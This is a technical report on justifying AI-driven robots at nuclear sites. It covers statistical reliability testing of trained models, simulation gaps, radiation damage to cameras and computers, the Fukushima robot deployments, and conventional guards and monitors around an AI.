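IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, describes this kind of calculation in an annex. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the annex is for information only. The standard assumes that the test conditions occur as often as they would in operation, that the tests are independent, that there is an adequate way to detect failures, and that the system stays the same. These assumptions are all harder to meet for a trained model than for a protection system.

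For a protection system, engineers can derive realistic test conditions from the plant's safety studies. In a study of a digital safety system at the Advanced Test Reactor in Idaho, the NRC used the reactor's risk assessment and a model of heat and coolant flow to identify when the system would have to act. Related research for the NRC estimates a separate failure probability for each type of accident. A large coolant leak and a ruptured steam generator tube produce different patterns of signals, so they exercise different parts of the software.

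No risk assessment lists the heaps of waste that will enter a cell. Developers often set aside part of their image collection for testing instead. Adelard accepts this as evidence that the model fits the data, but not as evidence that it will work once deployed, because the test images share any gaps in the collection.

Camera images can easily fail to be independent tests. Suppose a licensee photographs 30 batteries from 100 angles each and the model recognises all 3,000 images. If the images were independent tests, they would support a miss rate below 0.1 per cent. But if the model tends to recognise a given battery from every angle or from none, the images amount to only 30 tests, and the upper limit on the miss rate is 9.5 per cent. The correct limit is probably somewhere in between, but it cannot be calculated from the formula.

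After a model is retrained, testing must start again from zero. If developers keep retraining until a version passes, that version may have passed by luck. A model with a failure probability of 0.001 has a 5 per cent chance of passing all 2,995 tests. If the developers produce ten such models and test each one on fresh data, the chance that at least one passes is 40 per cent. A licensee should therefore report every version it tested, including those that failed.

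Test results are easy to judge for a protection system that either trips the reactor or does not. The test equipment in the Idaho study supplied the input signals, and NRC could set it to monitor automatically for the trip signal. For most AI tasks, Adelard expects a person to define the right answer or review the output, which it considers impractical on a large scale. At two minutes per object, checking 46,050 tests would take a person 1,535 hours, or about 40 working weeks.

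Reviewers can also be wrong. If they notice only half of the model's failures, it takes about 5,990 tests with no recorded failures, instead of 2,995, to support the same claim. If they mistake the same corroded batteries for scrap as the model does, no number of tests will reveal the error. A licensee could reduce this risk by opening or X-raying a sample of the objects, but that would make each test slower.

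### Why results do not carry over to untested inputs

Engineers rarely test conventional software with every possible input. If a program should trip a reactor when pressure exceeds 150 units, they test values such as 149, 150 and 151. The code contains one comparison, so a reviewer can see that it treats 120 and 130 alike. A few tests near the limit therefore cover a wide range of pressures.

Adelard describes the output of an AI model as often "a poorly behaved function of the inputs". A small change in the input may change the answer sharply, and another small change may reverse it. The sorting model may recognise a battery turned by 10 or 20 degrees but miss the same battery at 15. Errors also need not occur near cases that a person would consider borderline, so testers do not know where to concentrate their effort. A classifier of camera images may not even have a clear boundary to test.

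Random testing does not need interpolation, but it supports a weaker claim. If 2,995 batteries drawn at random from the real waste all pass, the licensee can claim that the model will miss fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the batteries in that waste, but cannot say which ones. That may be enough where a missed battery causes a small fire in a strong press, but not where one particular mistake would be catastrophic. To claim that the model never makes such a mistake, the licensee would need either a proof or a test of every relevant input.

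### Few examples and costly trials at nuclear sites

Even the weaker claim requires examples that a nuclear site may not have. If a building contained 400 batteries and a robot found all of them, the licensee could be 95 per cent confident that the robot's miss rate for similar waste was below about 0.75 per cent. But the robot would already have finished the work that this evidence was meant to justify.

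A car maker can combine records from thousands of vehicles on ordinary roads, but many nuclear cells are unique in layout, lighting and history, so a licensee has to justify every result it uses from another cell. Even apparently routine inspections depend on local conditions. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues, 2025) reports a workshop with six British regulatory and assurance bodies, including ONR. Its nuclear example assumes that the robot has a detailed map of inspection points and that radiation levels stay stable once it is in the room. Test results from such a room would not apply directly to one where either assumption was false.

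Accidents are the hardest conditions to collect data on. Adelard points out that plant faults and sensor failures make up a tiny part of real operating data, although the plant may rely on the AI most during these events. A reactor might run for decades without having a particular kind of accident, and deliberately causing one to collect data would create the hazard that the system is meant to prevent.

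At ten physical trials a day, 2,995 trials would take 300 working days, and 46,050 would take more than 18 years at 250 working days a year. A trial in a contaminated cell can also go wrong, for instance if the robot drops an object or gets stuck and someone has to recover it. The licensee can instead use a clean replica of the cell with harmless objects, but must then show that the replica resembles the real cell closely enough.

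### What simulation can add

Simulation makes it much easier to run the number of tests required. The University of Bristol's *New statistical testing methods enhance confidence in software for safe nuclear energy* describes running conventional nuclear software on simulated hardware, which could allow a very large number of tests at once. This suits a protection system because its inputs are a limited set of signals that engineers can calculate from the physics of the plant. A simulator for the sorting model, by contrast, has to produce realistic pictures of rust, glare and tangled rags.

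Suppose a sorting model passes 100,000 simulated tests without a failure. The formula gives 95 per cent confidence in a failure probability below 0.00003, but only for simulated waste. Let p be the failure probability on the kinds of scene that the simulator can produce, and δ the share of real scenes that are of some other kind. If the model fails on all of those other scenes, its overall failure probability is:

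(1 − δ)p + δ

If δ is 1 per cent, the worst-case failure probability is slightly above 1 per cent, however small p is. To claim a failure probability below 0.001 without knowing anything about the unsimulated scenes, the licensee must show that δ is below 0.001. That would take at least 2,995 randomly chosen real scenes, and every one would have to be of a kind that the simulator can produce.

Simulation still helps, because these scenes could come from recordings of people sorting the waste by remote control, before any AI acts. However, the calculation also assumes that the model responds to a simulated battery as it would to a real one. To check this, the licensee could rebuild 500 recorded scenes in the simulator and compare the model's answers. If the model made an error on the real image but not on the simulated one in 10 of the 500 pairs, the estimated gap would be 2 percentage points.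 That would rule out a claimed error rate of 0.001, even if the model had never failed in simulation.

A licensee has to measure the gap for its particular model, simulator and cell. CNSC, ONR and NRC warn that an AI may perform differently in tests and in service because of biased data, or different hardware or environmental conditions. Participants in the British workshop wanted simulated testing to supplement physical testing, starting in restricted environments before wider use. Simulation can help a licensee find errors cheaply and choose useful physical trials, but the final claim of reliability still depends on evidence from the cell.

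### Starting with some confidence

The classic objection to statistical testing is that it cannot confirm extremely high reliability for software, as Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argued in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. Requirements for aircraft systems, for example, include a probability of catastrophic failure below 1 in a billion per flight hour. Confirming this at 95 per cent confidence would take 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340 years with a thousand copies running day and night. Any licensee is likely to make a much weaker claim for a waste robot.

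Aviation authorities nevertheless certify aircraft software, and its record is very good. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, explain this by the evidence engineers have before testing begins. Careful design and checking might make an assessor 95 per cent confident that a system has no critical faults, or very few. After n failure-free hours, the assessor can then expect about another 10n hours without a critical failure. This method, conservative Bayesian inference, updates an initial degree of belief as evidence arrives, using the least favourable beliefs consistent with what the assessor can justify.

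Rushby's *Indefeasible Assurance* describes how confidence can grow in stages. Flight tests only need to justify the first six months of service, when few aircraft are flying. Experience from those months then justifies the next six with a larger fleet, and the operator can ground the fleet if a problem appears. A nuclear licensee could similarly start a robot on a small batch of waste, but one robot would accumulate experience much more slowly than hundreds of airliners do.

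A trained model also starts from a weaker position than aircraft software. Few people would believe that an image classifier has no errors at all, so an argument that relies on probable perfection is unsuitable. An assessor can instead start with some confidence that the error rate is low. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, give a simple formula for this case. If a claimed failure probability q_L is correct with probability p_L, and the failure probability is no worse than q_H if the claim is wrong, then the chance of failure at the next demand is at most:

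p_L q_L + (1 − p_L) q_H

Suppose an assessor is 99 per cent confident that a system's probability of failure is no worse than 1 in a billion, and certain that it is no worse than 1 in 1,000. Weighting the two figures by the assessor's confidence gives an upper bound of about 1 in 100,000, ten thousand times worse than the claim. Almost all of that bound comes from the 1 per cent chance that the claim is wrong, so lowering the claim to 1 in a trillion with the same confidence would hardly change it.

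*Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* (Strigini, 2025) gives a more intuitive example. If 90 per cent of newly certified airliner types had at most 1 accident in 10 million flights, but the other 10 per cent had 1 in 100, a passenger who knew nothing else about a new type would accept a risk of about 1 in 1,000 on a flight.

Accident-free operation gradually improves the bound. Bishop and colleagues calculate that an assessor who is 80 per cent confident in a claim of 1 in 100,000 needs 1,000 accident-free demands before believing a bound of 1 in 10,000. A very bad system would probably have failed within those 1,000 demands. The most worrying possibility is then a system that fails about once in 1,000 demands, which is bad enough to matter but could plausibly have survived. The classical calculation, which requires 30,000 or so tests, assumes no prior confidence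 and supports a different statement, about how often a bad system would fail the tests.

*Doubt in Safety Claims is Inevitable* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2025) shows that evidence for a weaker claim can also be valuable. Suppose a licensee is 90 per cent confident that its sorting model misses no more than 1 battery in 1,000, but the model might miss half if that claim is wrong. The chance of missing the next battery is then at most about 5 per cent. If separate evidence shows that the miss rate cannot exceed 2 per cent even when the main claim is wrong, the bound falls to about 0.3 per cent. Without that evidence, improving the main claim to 1 in 10,000 would leave the bound at about 5 per cent.

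The main objection to using these methods for AI is that someone has to justify the initial confidence. For conventional software, much of that confidence comes from the two legs of the safety case, which are weaker for a trained model. Entering "90 per cent" into the formula because the developers seem competent would hide the lack of justification. The history of similar models might eventually provide a better figure. Bishop and colleagues want companies and regulators to study how often past safety claims were wrong, and by how much.

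Without good initial evidence of reliability, more testing may not help. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) finds that when an assessor doubts the tests' independence, failure-free tests can first raise confidence and eventually destroy it. If the tests are nearly copies of one another, a system just short of the required reliability may pass all of them. A very long run of passes can therefore suggest that the tests are too alike rather than that the system is reliable. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) concludes that assessors should have enough evidence of reliability before such testing begins.

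### Whether a method exists for AI

In 2024, CNSC, ONR and NRC wrote that "no method exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component". They also considered it impossible, for most AI systems, to gain significant assurance of safety from testing alone. Researchers have nevertheless published methods that produce such figures. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) extend conservative Bayesian inference to classifiers that choose between two answers. Their example is a monitor in a self-driving car that either allows a planned movement or intervenes.

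They treat each decision by the monitor as one test and use an independent rule to determine whether it was right. Their example record has 50,000 decisions, with 2 unnecessary interventions and 2 failures to intervene. Combined with prior evidence, such a record gives a conservative level of confidence that the failure probability is below a chosen limit. Even without prior evidence, the classical calculation gives 95 per cent confidence that the monitor is wrong in no more than about 0.018 per cent of decisions.

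This figure applies only to a narrow set of conditions, which in the example might be a city junction with traffic signals, on a dry day, at 10 to 15 metres per second, with one version of the software. A decision at 15.1 metres per second falls outside that set. Salako and Muhammad acknowledge that successive decisions are only approximately independent, and suggest checking how much this affects the result. Their method does not account for uncertainty about which decisions were right. That can be hard to establish after an intervention, since a safe stop does not show that the car needed to stop. The same difficulty arises when a robot refuses to lift a fragile can, because nobody sees what would have happened if it had lifted it.

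The records also need to distinguish kinds of failure. Suppose a sorting model makes 4 errors on 50,000 objects, of which 1,000 are batteries. It missed 1 in 250 batteries if all 4 errors were batteries sent to the press, but none if all 4 were scrap put in the battery bin. Salako and Muhammad find that records without this detail can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when assessors try to use them cautiously.

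The regulators' statement is too strong if taken literally. A licensee can put a justified limit on the failure probability when the model is frozen, the waste stream is stable and the labels are reliable. But the regulators are right that no method gives a figure for the component alone that can be used at different sites, as a relay's failure rate can. The miss rate depends on the waste as well as the model, as in the earlier example of the button cells. No published method removes the need to show that future inputs will resemble those in the records.

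Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026) reflects this difficulty. Its table ranks AI risks by the consequences of a failure and how easily other equipment or people could detect it. The table leaves out how often failures occur, because this may be hard to determine. The paper gives the example of inputs unlike the training data, for which any estimate of likelihood would be very uncertain. It also recommends research on the limits of testing and on how doubt about a reliability claim should affect an ALARP argument.

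A licensee could still make the modest claim that the waste robot's model misses fewer than 1 in 100 batteries. Testing it on a few hundred real batteries, varied enough to count as separate tests, might be enough to support this. The claim would hold only while the waste, cameras and computer stayed much as they were during the tests.

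## What radiation does to the robot's sensors, computer and model

Radiation changes a robot's cameras and computer from the condition in which they were tested. It deposits energy throughout the robot, and the damage builds up until some part stops working, which limits how long the robot can work. A single particle can also flip a bit, turning a 0 into a 1 or a 1 into a 0, in an otherwise undamaged computer. This can make the robot's model give a wrong answer with no sign that anything has gone wrong.

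### Accumulated dose and single particles

Engineers measure accumulated dose in grays (Gy), where one gray is one joule of energy absorbed per kilogram of material. Most of the dose in a waste cell comes from gamma rays, which pass through the robot's casing and knock electrons loose inside its chips. Some of the charge stays trapped in the chips' insulating layers and changes the voltage at which transistors switch. The chip may then draw more current, slow down and eventually stop. Gamma rays also create light-absorbing defects in ordinary glass, so camera lenses made of it gradually turn brown.

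Neutrons cause most single-particle errors at nuclear sites. A neutron usually passes through a chip, but occasionally one hits an atomic nucleus, and the fragments release enough charge to flip a bit in memory. The memory still works, and the computer can correct the error by rewriting the correct value. A gamma ray normally releases too little charge in one place to flip a bit.

In a decommissioning cell, the accumulated gamma dose is usually a bigger problem than neutrons, because fission produces most neutrons and largely stops when a reactor shuts down. Spent fuel and some plutonium waste still emit neutrons. Near an operating core, neutrons make bit flips a constant concern, and the gamma dose is also high.

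*Towards Robotically Supported Decommissioning of Nuclear Sites* (Mascarich, Wilson and colleagues, 2017) reports dose rates from a few times natural background to many sieverts per hour at accident sites and places that hold spent fuel. The sievert adjusts a dose for its effect on people, but for gamma rays one sievert is about one gray (Gy). A whole-body dose of 5 Gy could well kill a person, but ordinary electronics can often withstand much more.

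### How long a robot can stay

Suppose a robot's computer tolerates 100 Gy. At 10 Gy per hour, it lasts 10 hours. If it first spends 2 hours beside a waste drum at 20 Gy per hour, it uses up 40 Gy and has 6 hours left in the rest of the cell at 10 Gy per hour. These numbers are illustrative, but an operator can do the same calculation with measured ones.

In *Using Machine Learning for Anomaly Detection on a System-on-Chip under Gamma Radiation*, Wächter, Kasap and colleagues (2022) exposed six computer boards of the same type, costing about £100 each, to gamma rays from cobalt-60. Each board ran calculations and sent the results to a laptop until the board failed. None worked again. Multiplying each board's dose rate by its survival time gives its dose at failure.

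| Dose rate (Gy per hour) | Time until the board stopped | Dose at failure (Gy) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,209 | 1 h 56 min | 2,340 |
| 2,469 | 39 min | 1,610 |
| 5,137 | 23 min | 1,990 |
| 5,871 | 20 min | 1,940 |
| 7,707 | 13 min | 1,620 |
| 16,966 | 7 min | 1,970 |

The longest survival time was about 17 times the shortest, but the largest dose was less than one and a half times the smallest. Planning with a dose budget is therefore reasonable, as long as the budget allows for variation between boards. However, all six dose rates were very high, and a board might tolerate a different dose if the radiation built up over months.

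A computer with more processing power may tolerate less radiation. *Single Event Effects and Total Ionizing Dose Radiation Testing of NVIDIA Jetson* reports initial results for the Jetson Orin AGX, a small computer that can run neural networks on a robot, and gives its limit as 190 Gy. It would reach that dose in 19 hours at 10 Gy per hour. A University of Manchester thesis, *The radiation tolerance and development of robotic platforms*, gives an expected dose of up to 5,000 Gy a year for a decommissioning robot. At that average rate, the Orin would last about two weeks, and the boards in the table would last four to six months.

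The budget depends on the robot's weakest part, which may not be its main chip. *Radiation studies performed on the High Luminosity ATLAS TileCal link Daughterboard* (2022) describes a gamma test of a circuit board for a particle detector at CERN. The board ran to 220 Gy, but the electronics in its cooling fan failed at around 140 Gy. In the Manchester thesis, commercial voltage regulators were a weak point, and a regulator built from separate components tolerated more radiation. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025) describes a proton-beam test of Trillium, one of Google's AI chips, for possible use on satellites. The chip's high-speed memory began to show irregularities at 20 Gy, while everything else ran correctly up to 150 Gy.

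Designers can make a robot's dose budget last longer with shielding, distance and limited exposure time, the measures that *Irradiation test and hardness design for mobile rescue robot in nuclear environment* (2019) applies to a robot with an arm. A shield that halves the dose rate doubles the working time, but a small robot cannot carry much lead. Doubling the computer's distance from a small source cuts its dose rate to a quarter, but the camera on the gripper has to stay close to the work.

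Wächter and colleagues suggest using cheap boards and replacing each one before it fails. They trained software to recognise abnormal voltages and temperatures. In the slowest test, it raised the alarm after about 11 minutes, although the board went on working for nearly two hours. In another, according to the published times, the alarm came only about half a minute before the board stopped sending results. The training data came from the same six boards, so the experiment does not show how well the software would work on a new one.

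### How often bits flip

An engineer can estimate how many bits will flip per hour by multiplying the cross-section per bit, the neutron flux and the number of bits. The cross-section is the effective target area of one bit, and the flux is the number of neutrons that cross each square centimetre per hour.

*Trikarenos* (2024) reports a measured cross-section for an experimental processor made with 28-nanometre technology. In a neutron beam, its 2.56 million bits of memory had 18,786 upsets, which gives about 1.08 × 10⁻¹⁴ square centimetres per bit. Suppose a robot's computer has 64 megabytes of similar memory, or 512 million bits. At sea level, cosmic rays produce about 13 neutrons per square centimetre per hour, so the expected rate is:

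1.08 × 10⁻¹⁴ × 13 × 512,000,000 ≈ 0.00007 upsets per hour

That is one upset in about 19 months. Near an operating reactor, an illustrative flux of 1,000 neutrons per square centimetre per second would raise the rate to one every three minutes. The true rate could be quite different, because the cross-section depends on the chip and the neutrons' energy.

The effect of a bit flip depends on which bit flips. If a network stores a weight of 0.5 as a 32-bit floating-point number, flipping the last bit changes the weight by about 0.00000006. Flipping the highest bit of the exponent changes the weight to about 1.7 × 10³⁸, which could swamp every other number in the calculation.

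The effect of a flipped bit also depends on where it is. A flip in a temporary result affects one image, but a flip in a stored weight affects every later image until the computer reloads the weights. In the meantime, the robot is running a slightly different model from the one the licensee tested. Reloading the weights every minute from a protected copy would limit the damage to a minute's work.

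### Neural networks in a neutron beam

*Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks* (Fernandes dos Santos, Kritikakou and colleagues, 2022) measured these effects on two types of NVIDIA graphics processor. The researchers ran neural networks on the processors in neutron beams at laboratories in Britain and the United States. The networks find or classify objects in photographs, and each had at least 24 hours of beam time. The researchers compared the outputs with the correct ones, and kept errors below 1 in 1,000 runs so that two particles would rarely affect the same run.

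A particle could have no effect, crash the program or change the output silently. The researchers called a silent error critical if it changed which objects the network found or how it classified them. Crashes were more common than silent errors in every setup. This is partly reassuring, because a simple timer can detect a crash and restart the computer.

The table gives the share of silent errors that were critical, with and without error-correcting memory. This memory stores extra check bits so it can correct one flipped bit and detect two.

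| Object detector | Critical share without error correction | Critical share with error correction |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv1 | 8% | 61% |
| Faster R-CNN | 5% | 25% |
| YOLOv3, 16-bit numbers | Not tested | 21% |
| YOLOv3, 32-bit numbers | Not tested | 27% |

Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues report that error correction removed many harmless errors but did not reduce the critical ones, so the critical share rose. Error correction protects the memory but not the circuits that calculate and schedule work, where one particle can corrupt a whole block of results. It also increased crashes by up to 30 per cent on the older processor, because the program stops when the memory detects a double bit flip. The researchers published only relative error rates, to protect commercial information, so a licensee could not calculate a failure probability from them.

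A beam test cannot count the particles that had no effect, so the researchers also used software to inject faults, 2,000 of each type for each version of YOLOv3. Flipping a single bit changed the network's output in 2.9 per cent of cases with 32-bit numbers and 9.3 per cent with 16-bit numbers. A mixture that included more severe faults, such as replacing results in 32 parallel calculations at once, raised these figures to 25.7 and 27.6 per cent. The mixture came close to the critical share seen in the beam, while single flips alone underestimated it by a factor of about 9 for 32-bit numbers. Flipping single bits is an easy test to run, but a licensee that uses no other could badly underestimate the risk.

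Results for smaller processors vary. *Evaluation of Xilinx Deep Learning Processing Unit under Neutron Irradiation* (2022) reports about 0.7 upsets per classification run for a neural-network accelerator in the beam, and estimates that fewer than 0.78 per cent of upsets caused a critical error. *Experimental evaluation of neutron-induced errors on a multicore RISC-V platform* (2022) compares five programs on a low-power chip. A network for reading handwritten digits had 3.2 times the average rate of silent errors and 54 per cent fewer crashes than average, so its faults were more likely to go unnoticed than those in the other programs.

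Silent errors may still be rare compared with the model's ordinary mistakes. Google's proton test gave a cross-section for silent errors of 6 to 9 × 10⁻⁹ square centimetres for the whole chip. If neutrons had the same effect, a flux of 1,000 per square centimetre per second would cause one silent error every 31 to 46 hours. At ten images per second, the robot would process more than a million images in that time, and a sorting model that misses 1 battery in 100 would make far more errors than that even without radiation. In a waste cell with few neutrons, bit flips should hardly change the miss rate unless they persist in the weights. Bit flips matter more near a core, where the flux may be much higher and the licensee may need a much lower failure probability.

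### What protection costs

Error-correcting memory typically needs 8 check bits for every 64 bits of data, or an eighth more memory. Protecting the calculation adds more overhead. A computer can process every image twice and compare the answers, but it then handles half as many images per second and can't tell from a disagreement which answer is right. If it processes each image three times, it can take a majority vote, but at a third of the speed. The *Trikarenos* processor has three cores that do the same work. In the beam, it recovered from all 13 recorded disagreements between the cores.

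The repeated runs need separate copies of the weights. Otherwise, a flipped bit would affect every run, and they would all give the same wrong answer. Repetition protects only against faults in the computer, so the runs will also all be wrong if the model never learned to recognise swollen batteries. Rejecting any number outside its normal range takes less computation. This would catch a weight of 1.7 × 10³⁸ but not a small change that alters the label.

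Hardened chips, whose makers alter the materials and circuit layout to resist radiation, are much more expensive than ordinary chips and usually slower. NASA's Perseverance rover on Mars has a hardened processor that runs at up to 200 megahertz. Its companion helicopter, Ingenuity, used a commercial phone processor with a clock speed about ten times higher. A hardened chip may be fast enough to control a robot's motors but too slow to run a large network on every camera image. The designer could switch to a smaller model, but it would probably make more errors unrelated to radiation.

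The alternative is to leave the computer outside the cell, where ordinary chips last for years. The robot then depends on its connection to the computer, and its cameras still have to go into the cell.

### Cameras that change during the job

When gamma rays strike an image sensor, they release charge that the camera records as light, so white specks appear in different places in each image. As damage accumulates, some pixels become permanently bright, and the lens browns, which darkens the whole image. A sorting model trained on clean photographs may never have processed an image like this.

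More specks appear as the dose rate rises, so the pictures are likely to be worst when the camera is closest to the most radioactive objects. Taking the median value of each pixel over three successive images removes most of the specks, but it can smear a moving object and does not correct for a browned lens.

A licensee could irradiate a spare camera in stages, use it to photograph batteries and scrap at each stage, and add these images to the training data. If the camera behaves differently when it is new, half worn and nearly worn out, the licensee would need 299 passes in each condition to claim a miss rate below 1 per cent, or 897 in all instead of 299. The licensee should also replace the camera before its dose exceeds the range covered by the tests.

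Less is known about other sensors. Mascarich and colleagues wrote in 2017 that researchers had shown how radiation affects cameras, but had not comprehensively studied many other common robot sensors. They wanted such studies to consider what the robot uses each sensor for. If the sensor in a shoulder joint drifts by 2 degrees, a gripper at the end of a one-metre arm will be about 3.5 centimetres from where the computer calculates it to be. That error might not matter for an arm that holds a lamp, but it could push a gripper through the wall of a can.

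In some radiation detectors, the pulses from separate particles merge at very high dose rates and the reading falls, so the inspection robot in the formal verification study might not slow down where the radiation is strongest.

### How the AI and its monitor can fail together

A monitor that is meant to stop the robot receives the same dose as the AI's computer if the two are mounted side by side. Going by the six gamma tests, two of those boards at 2,000 Gy per hour would both stop after 48 to 70 minutes, so a job long enough to disable one would probably disable the other soon afterwards. Suppose the computer and the monitor each have a 1 in 100 chance of failing during a job. Multiplying the two probabilities gives a 1 in 10,000 chance that both fail, which is far too low because it assumes the failures are independent.

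Separate computers can also depend on the same sensor. *Safe-ROS* (Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis, 2025) describes an inspection robot with a navigation system and a separate safety program that stops it when an obstacle comes within 5 centimetres. The researchers used model checking to verify the program's decisions, but the program gets its distances from the same lidar, or laser scanner, as the navigation system. If radiation made the lidar overestimate distances, the robot could drive towards a wall and the safety program would not stop it, even though its decision was correct for the data it received. The researchers claim to verify only the safety rules, not the processing of sensor data.

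Wächter and colleagues kept their monitoring electronics outside the irradiation chamber and ran wires to the board inside. A licensee could do the same, or give the monitor a different type of sensor. It could also set the motors to stop whenever the monitor's signal disappears, in case the monitor fails.

However, stopping is not always a safe state in a radiation field. A robot that halts at 10 Gy per hour keeps accumulating dose towards its 100 Gy limit while people decide what to do. The same applies to the inspection robot in Emergency Retrieval mode. If nobody can retrieve it within a few hours, it may become radioactive waste.

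### The robots at Fukushima Daiichi

The Fukushima Daiichi power station in Japan, where three reactors melted down after the 2011 tsunami, is the best-known test of robots in extreme radiation. Zhang et al. report in *Radiation Tolerance of Robotic Arm* that several robots sent to explore the reactors failed very quickly from extremely high doses. They add that such doses are uncommon in decommissioning, although many people in the industry have assumed that radiation would immediately disable any modern electronics.

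Radiation did not cause all the losses. In October 2011, the robot Quince was stranded in the reactor 2 building after its communication cable failed. In April 2015, a snake-like robot got stuck inside the containment vessel of reactor 1 after about three hours, and the plant's operator, TEPCO, abandoned it. In February 2017, TEPCO withdrew a cleaning robot from reactor 2 after about two hours because its camera image had darkened. The company initially estimated a dose rate of up to 650 sieverts per hour from the noise in the images. A week later, another robot got stuck in the same reactor when one of its tracks jammed, probably on debris, and it is still there.

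Of these four cases, only the darkened camera was clearly due to radiation, and TEPCO recovered that robot. Hardened electronics would probably not have saved the other three. Better judgement about where to drive might have saved them, but the operators were looking at poor pictures of a place nobody had seen since the accident, and no AI had training data from it either.

TEPCO used a telescopic device to take two samples of melted fuel from reactor 2, the first in November 2024 and the second in April 2025. Before the first sample, the device's cameras stopped sending pictures, and TEPCO suspected that radiation was the cause and replaced them. Together the samples weighed about 0.9 grams, according to Jiji Press' *TEPCO Begins Probe inside Meltdown-Hit Fukushima Reactor* (2026). About 880 tons of material remain, so TEPCO has removed roughly one part in a billion.

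On 2 October 2026, TEPCO began inserting a much larger robot arm into reactor 2. AFP's *Robot arm unveiled for Fukushima debris removal* (2026) reports that the arm is 22 metres long and weighs about 4.6 tons. Jiji Press expects this stage to take about half a year. High-pressure water jets will cut away rails and cables that block the arm, and its cameras and other instruments will record the inside of the vessel in 3D. TEPCO plans to collect a few more grams of debris in 2027. AFP expects full-scale removal no earlier than 2037.

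People operate the arm remotely, so it needs no autonomy to do this work. The Yomiuri Shimbun's *Fukushima N-Plant Debris Retrieval Robot to Be Deployed* (2026) notes that the arm can reach a much wider area than the telescopic device, and that because it enters through an opening in the vessel, its operators can try to pull it back if something fails. Teleoperation also suits tasks in better-known surroundings. In August 2026, The Japan Times' *Tepco begins removal of radioactive spent fuel from Fukushima No. 2 reactor* (2026) reported that TEPCO was using a remote-controlled crane to load spent fuel from the reactor's storage pool into casks, and had removed 7 of 587 assemblies.

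### Losing contact where nobody can follow

A free-moving robot can explore places an arm cannot reach, but operators have more trouble staying in contact with it. Thick concrete and steel block radio signals, and a cable can catch on pipes or debris. The Debrief describes a wireless chip from the Institute of Science Tokyo that tolerates strong gamma radiation and could replace complex cabling for groups of robots. The chip should keep a radio working longer, but the walls would still weaken its signal.

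A robot has to make more decisions for itself when its connection is worse, so it needs to carry a more powerful computer into the radiation. There, the computer may wear out sooner and the cameras give it worse pictures. People are also least able to correct a mistake or recover the robot in these places. The licensee therefore has the least evidence that autonomy will work in the places where it is most useful.

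A simple rule can cover some of these situations. Suppose a robot has a 10-hour dose budget, has used 6 hours of it, and needs 2 hours to return. If it loses contact, it can wait up to 2 hours for the connection to come back and then retrace its recorded route. This is automation and needs no trained model. The rule fails if something has fallen across the route. The robot then has to find another way out or stay where it is and be lost when its budget runs out.

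## Guards and monitors that limit what the AI can do

A rule that brings a robot home after it loses contact does not use the robot's AI model, so it works however badly the model performs. Engineers can put other conventional limits around an AI, such as a metal stop that keeps an arm away from a wall, or a short program that rejects any speed above a maximum. A licensee can use established methods to specify and test these guards, and sometimes to prove them correct.

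Guards and monitors are central to Adelard's approach, in which licensees justify the system around the AI one hazard at a time. Licensees can claim that the AI's failure is harmless, that something else will prevent the harm, or that the AI removes a larger risk.

### Three ways to justify an AI that makes mistakes

An AI's failure may be harmless because the AI is separate from anything that keeps the site safe. For example, a program that searches a protection system's logs for trends cannot trip the reactor or prevent a trip. An engineer may still act on the results, so Adelard wants users to know that an AI produced them.

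An AI can also control part of the plant harmlessly if every output it could give is safe. Suppose an AI sets the flow of cooling water through a pipe, and engineers have shown that any flow between 40 and 60 litres per minute is acceptable. Mechanical stops on the valve keep the flow in that range. The AI may choose a wasteful flow, but the equipment will not overheat, even if no person or monitor checks the AI's choice.

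This argument gets harder as the AI controls more settings, because every combination must be safe. Ten settings with ten possible values each have 10 billion combinations. The guard should also restrict how fast a setting can change. Adelard warns that an AI may be so sensitive to noise that its output oscillates while the true signal stays constant. A valve that swings between 40 and 60 litres per minute every few seconds stays within its limits but will soon wear out.

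If some of the AI's outputs are dangerous, the licensee can claim that other equipment or a person will prevent the harm. That equipment or person then has to notice the danger and act in time, which is much more demanding than fitting a stop on a valve.

To claim that the AI removes a larger risk, the licensee has to count the risk of recovering from its failures. Suppose a robot spares workers a total dose of 5 millisieverts a year, but each retrieval when it gets stuck exposes workers to a total of 20 millisieverts. If it gets stuck once every ten years, retrieval adds an average of 2 millisieverts a year, and the robot still reduces the total dose by 3. If it gets stuck every two years, retrieval adds an average of 10 millisieverts a year, and workers receive 5 more than they would without the robot.

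Adelard thinks this claim is hard to defend where a conventional system already does the job adequately and the AI does slightly better on some inputs. The claim is more promising where AI makes something new possible, such as replacing one large vehicle with a fleet of small ones, so that a single crash does less harm. But identical vehicles may all make the same mistake. Developers could vary the training for each vehicle, but the licensee would then have to test every version.

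### What each kind of monitor can detect

Conventional monitors cannot check every answer an AI gives, so they look for signs of trouble in the AI's surroundings, internal state or outputs. When they find one, they raise an alarm, block a command, stop the machine or hand control to a person.

An environment monitor checks that conditions stay within the operational design domain, the range in which the system is meant to work. In the waste cell, a light meter could pause the sorting robot whenever the lamps fall below the brightness used in the tests. Brightness is easy to monitor because it is a single number, but no instrument measures whether a heap of waste resembles the training images.

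Researchers are developing detectors that learn what the training data look like and flag unfamiliar inputs. These detectors are trained models too, so they have many of the same problems as the AI they monitor. If a new type of battery looks much like an ordinary can, the detector may not flag it. Some detection methods also make the AI's predictions less accurate. Adelard advises licensees not to rely heavily on these detectors.

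A licensee can instead narrow the domain until instruments can check whether the AI is within it, or change the surroundings to suit the AI. For example, it could install more lamps, or have a conveyor present objects one at a time on a plain background. At the extreme, it could let the AI act only on inputs that it has already handled correctly in tests, but this would remove most of the reason for using AI, which is its ability to handle new inputs. The domain is also specific to a location. CNSC, ONR and NRC give the example of a camera system that monitors an auxiliary building for fire. A licensee that moved it to a room of safety equipment would have to consider the new conditions.

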